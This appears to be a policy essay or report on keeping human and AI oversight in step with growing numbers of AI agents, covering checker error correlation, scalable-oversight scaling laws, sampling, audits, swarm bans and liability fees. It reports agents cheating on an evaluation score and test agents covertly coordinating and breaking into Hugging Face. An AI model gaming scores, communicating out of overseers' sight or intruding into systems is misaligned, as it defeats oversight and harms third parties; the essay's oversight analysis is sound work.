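Agents do far worse at judging whether a change is a good idea. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied 2,870 changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary prose how to behave in a project. People had raised 1,962 valid concerns about some of these changes, for example that a rule was unnecessary, outdated or false. Three review agents with access to the whole project raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the same concerns. The test did not count valid points that people had not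 made, so it understates how useful the agents' reviews were. Still, a firm with few human reviewers would do well to assign them to these files, because one careless line can affect everything an agent does afterwards. At present, 71.9% of the changes get no substantive review.

Automated review can handle large volumes. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how a large AI conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. Their preference is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reviews missed.

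### Errors that checkers share

A firm might hope to catch what one AI checker misses by adding another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share accepted by both = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

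Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims are accepted by both models. With a correlation of 0.36, this share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

Using probes that read the internal states of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. But both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one. Choosing a second checker from another developer is therefore no substitute for choosing an accurate one. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false.

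They also propose a test that needs no answer key. The firm asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The test gives a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. But *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, found that different models caught "surprisingly uncorrelated" errors.

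The type of task may explain the difference. A model judging a claim has only two answers to choose from, but a model reviewing a paper can look for problems in many places, so two reviewers may well overlook different things. If so, using several AI reviewers would help more when finding faults in a long document than when approving or refusing an action.

People are another source of independent judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three human raters with AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. The raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet, one of the models, was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the questions the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78% of the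 time.

Getting that benefit was much harder. When raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A different kind of help from Google's Gemini had a similar effect. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the AI got right, where the firm needed them least. Shi and colleagues also tried automatic rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. On average, even the best rules did 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two alone.

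What an AI assistant shows human raters seems to affect whether they trust it appropriately. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that raters relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. The study also found that using the AI's confidence to choose between human and AI ratings beat using either alone, so such rules can work on some tasks.

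A firm can't assume that its reviewers will improve on its AI checker. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent, therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. A firm could measure it by giving its reviewers cases that the AI checker is known to get wrong, with and without the checker's advice.

### Weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

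An AI checker also has to keep up with the agents it checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to detect or contain an opponent. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 of every 11 games. They estimate that an overseer 400 points behind its opponent succeeds in 51.7% of debates, where it must decide which of two debaters is right. Its success rate is 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% at finding backdoors in code and 9.4% at preventing a simulated escape.

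The models date from early 2025, and the games are much simpler than real oversight. Debate's large advantage is still interesting because better debaters were no better at fooling the judge, while better judges were more accurate. This suggests that how a firm arranges its checks can partly make up for a weaker checker. But if a firm keeps last year's checker while adopting each new agent, its checks will probably get worse even if it loses no staff.

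Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's judgements, has a similar limitation. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models are closer in size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested what happens when the data change after the weak model has learned its task. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model ended up worse than the weak one.

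AI agents can also do some of the research on better checking, which might keep output per overseer growing. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving weak-to-strong training and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model could achieve. Claude agents reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The test used small models, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

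A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents known problems to fix, such as deception and flattery. The agents took six hours on average to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one.

Both studies used a score to judge which ideas worked. The agents in the first study also found unexpected ways to cheat on the score, and Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. Automated research may therefore produce checking tools faster while increasing demand for people who can write good tests.

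### What a sample can detect

Some checks don't have to grow with the load at all. If a share p of all actions is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen actions include at least one faulty one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 actions is faulty, checking about 3,000 actions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. This number is practically the same whether the agents take 100,000 actions a month or 100 million. At five minutes each, the checks take 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.

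The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault on sight. A reviewer who notices half of the faults would need about 6,000 checks. One with the 13.6% detection rate of the testers Anthropic hired would need about 22,000.

Sampling can also reveal one fault without stopping the rest. If agents take a million actions a month and 1,000 are faulty, 3,000 checks will find about three of the faults. Those three may be enough to find and remove a common cause, so sampling works well for faults that recur and that the firm can survive a few times. It works badly for rare disasters, because finding a fault that occurs once in a million actions takes about three million checks. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the true fault rate could still be close to one in 1,000.

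Risk tiers are meant to catch the actions that could do serious harm if a firm missed them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action, and recommends matching the checks to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact.

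If people had to check only the 0.8% of agent actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample, the number of checks would fall by a factor of 125, enough to offset almost seven years of growth at one doubling a year. The actual reduction in work would be smaller, because the remaining checks are probably the hardest and some actions will be misclassified. A firm can limit the damage from misclassification by checking every high-risk action and a random sample of 3,000 others to find out what kinds of danger it is missing.

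The Singapore Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A clean sample could be part of the evidence, but only for the model the firm was using when it took the sample. New models arrive every few months, so the firm would have to repeat the sample after each change. Otherwise, it would be giving agents autonomy based on an earlier model's results.

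### Training and keeping overseers

Measured results from programmes that train people to oversee AI agents are hard to find. The best guide to how far a training programme's success rate can fall is air traffic control, where the rate for recruits went from 81% to 61%. If the firm's 400 successful recruits a year reflected a 61% success rate, restoring it to 81% would produce 531 a year and raise coverage in year 4 from 11% to 14%.

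That gain is small by itself, as are the gains from the other staffing remedies in the table. But the effects of staffing and better tools multiply. If output per overseer grows by 50% a year, doubling the number of recruits raises coverage in year 4 from 57% to 92%, a gain of 35 percentage points instead of seven. A firm that expects its tools to improve therefore has more reason to train people, as long as people still have to run them.

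Improving retention helps sooner than recruiting more people. Halving attrition gives the firm 50 more overseers in the first year, while extra recruits make no difference until the third count. The overseers who stay are also the ones who can teach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests keeping their skills up by leaving a proportion of decisions for people to make without an agent. Planting errors for overseers to find would show whether this practice is enough.

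The law can create demand for training. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. If training takes two years, a firm that must comply in December 2027 would have needed to start by December 2025.

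### Limits tied to the capacity to check

A firm can also close the gap by running fewer agents. At ten agents per overseer, the firm in the model would have 160,000 agents in year 4 but could properly oversee only about 18,000. If it ran only those 18,000, coverage would be 100%, but it would give up 89% of the agents it wanted.

The firm can set such a limit without forecasting how long the doubling will last, because the number of agents follows the capacity to check them. The limit also gives managers a reason to invest in oversight, since each additional overseer lets them run ten more agents. If output per overseer grew by 50% a year, the limit in year 4 would be about 92,000 agents, so better checking makes the limit much less restrictive.

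*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a version that a firm could adopt by itself. The firm sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load goes over that limit, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or gets more reviewers. In the short run, the firm would have to rely mostly on slowing and pausing. The limit should also depend on how many planted errors reviewers catch. Otherwise a firm could raise its official capacity by having reviewers read faster.

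*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a limit based on what people understand. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research at an AI company, study it, and then, at short notice, question the people responsible for it. They could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. For each important part, at least one of them would have to be able to explain it, though nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does.

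If the team failed an audit, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the company could also have to withdraw systems it had already released. The audits would sample the company's work, so their number would not have to grow with the number of agents. For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, the auditors would need 17 random audits if a quarter of all projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would.

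Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the original rate for code that showed signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. The figures cover somewhat different groups of contributors, but together they suggest that people now write roughly as many comments as before on almost three times as much code, as expected if reviewing capacity stayed nearly constant while the load grew. The share of non-AI changes reviewed by someone remained about 80%, so a company that tracked only that share would have missed the decline in comments per line.

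The proposal has several problems, most of which its authors discuss:

| Objection | Reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| A company that pauses will fall behind its competitors | Outside mandates can bind all of them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised access to outside evaluators | The promises cover access, not pausing, and a national mandate does not bind foreign competitors |
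| Audits take up scarce experts' time | A modest number can detect a widespread loss of understanding | Convincing for widespread failures, but rare ones need many more audits |
| Auditors depend on the company for money or access | The company should not choose its own auditor, and another body should oversee the auditors | Sound in principle, but the market has few auditors and few companies to audit |
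| AI can review AI's work | Nobody has shown that AI review alone is adequate | Stronger for judging research than for finding ordinary bugs, where agents already do well |

No AI company has tried these audits yet, so nobody knows how often good teams would fail them or how long the pauses would last. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a trial without binding consequences as the next step, and it could measure both.

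Other proposals limit what goes into AI development. Bodkin and colleagues mention checkpoints at set capability levels, caps on the computing power used for research on more capable systems, and a compulsory delay before a new model may help with AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than understanding, but a cap on it is only loosely related to oversight. If better tools doubled the amount of work people could check, a limit tied to checking capacity would rise, but a fixed cap on computing power would stay the same.

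### Davenport's ban on swarms

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues for outlawing large swarms of agents. He says that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that no team of people could follow a larger one. He cites an incident in which OpenAI was testing 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Davenport also points out that even the researchers who hope agents will monitor each other regard this as an unsolved problem.

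A ban would be simple to state and would not depend on a firm's own estimate of its capacity. But the number of agents is a poor guide to how much checking they need. Davenport's other example is the swarm of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI used to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. A computer can check the proof without anyone following what each agent did. But OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had used a human researcher's private data, and checking the proof would not show whether they had. People still needed to oversee what the agents had access to, even if they did not need to read all the agents' work.

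Nobody had set up the agents in the Hugging Face incident as a swarm, so a law against swarms might not have applied until they had started to cooperate. To apply sooner, the law would have to limit how many agents can reach each other or require firms to isolate them. A firm could also evade a limit on the number of agents by giving each one more work. And a limit of ten would rule out many harmless uses, such as sorting thousands of documents. A limit based on risk and checking capacity would rule out far fewer.

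### Making deployers pay for checking

Firms skip checks partly because other people bear some of the harm, and liability could change this. Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions causes $10,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $10 per action. A check that costs $5 and catches 80% of the faults prevents $8 of expected harm per action, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the firm bears only 30% of the harm, the check saves the firm just $2.40, and it will not pay $5. If the firm were liable for all the harm, the check would save it $8, and it would pay.

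Liability works only if someone can establish who caused the harm. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this is difficult with agents, because harm may come from a combination of a model, its tools and the way a firm uses it, which often involve different companies. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what a firm could pay.

A fee on unchecked actions avoids both problems, because the government would not have to wait for harm or prove who caused it. In the example, any fee above $2.60 per unchecked action would make it cheaper for the firm to check. The government would still have to decide what counts as a check. If clicking "approve" were enough, firms would pay people to click without reviewing the work. One solution would be to exempt work from the fee only if the firm's reviewers catch a required share of planted errors.

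A fee would slow the growth of unchecked work immediately, and the revenue could pay to train overseers who qualify later, much as fees from drug companies paid for more reviewers at the FDA. If the government set the fee too high for harmless actions, it would discourage useful work, so the fee should depend on each action's risk. That again requires classifying actions, which is difficult, and firms would have a financial incentive to get theirs classified as harmless.

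The EU could start with a simpler change by requiring firms that deploy high-risk AI systems to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, and to build in oversight measures or specify them for deployers. But it does not clearly require deployers to implement the specified measures. Such a duty would place the cost of checking on the firms that decide how many agents to run.

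Governments could also require AI developers to pay licensed private organisations to check their compliance with the rules, as Hadfield and Clark have proposed. The market for auditors is small, and this would give them a steadier income and a reason to train more people. But developers who could choose their auditors would tend to prefer lenient ones. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and test them by planting errors for them to find.
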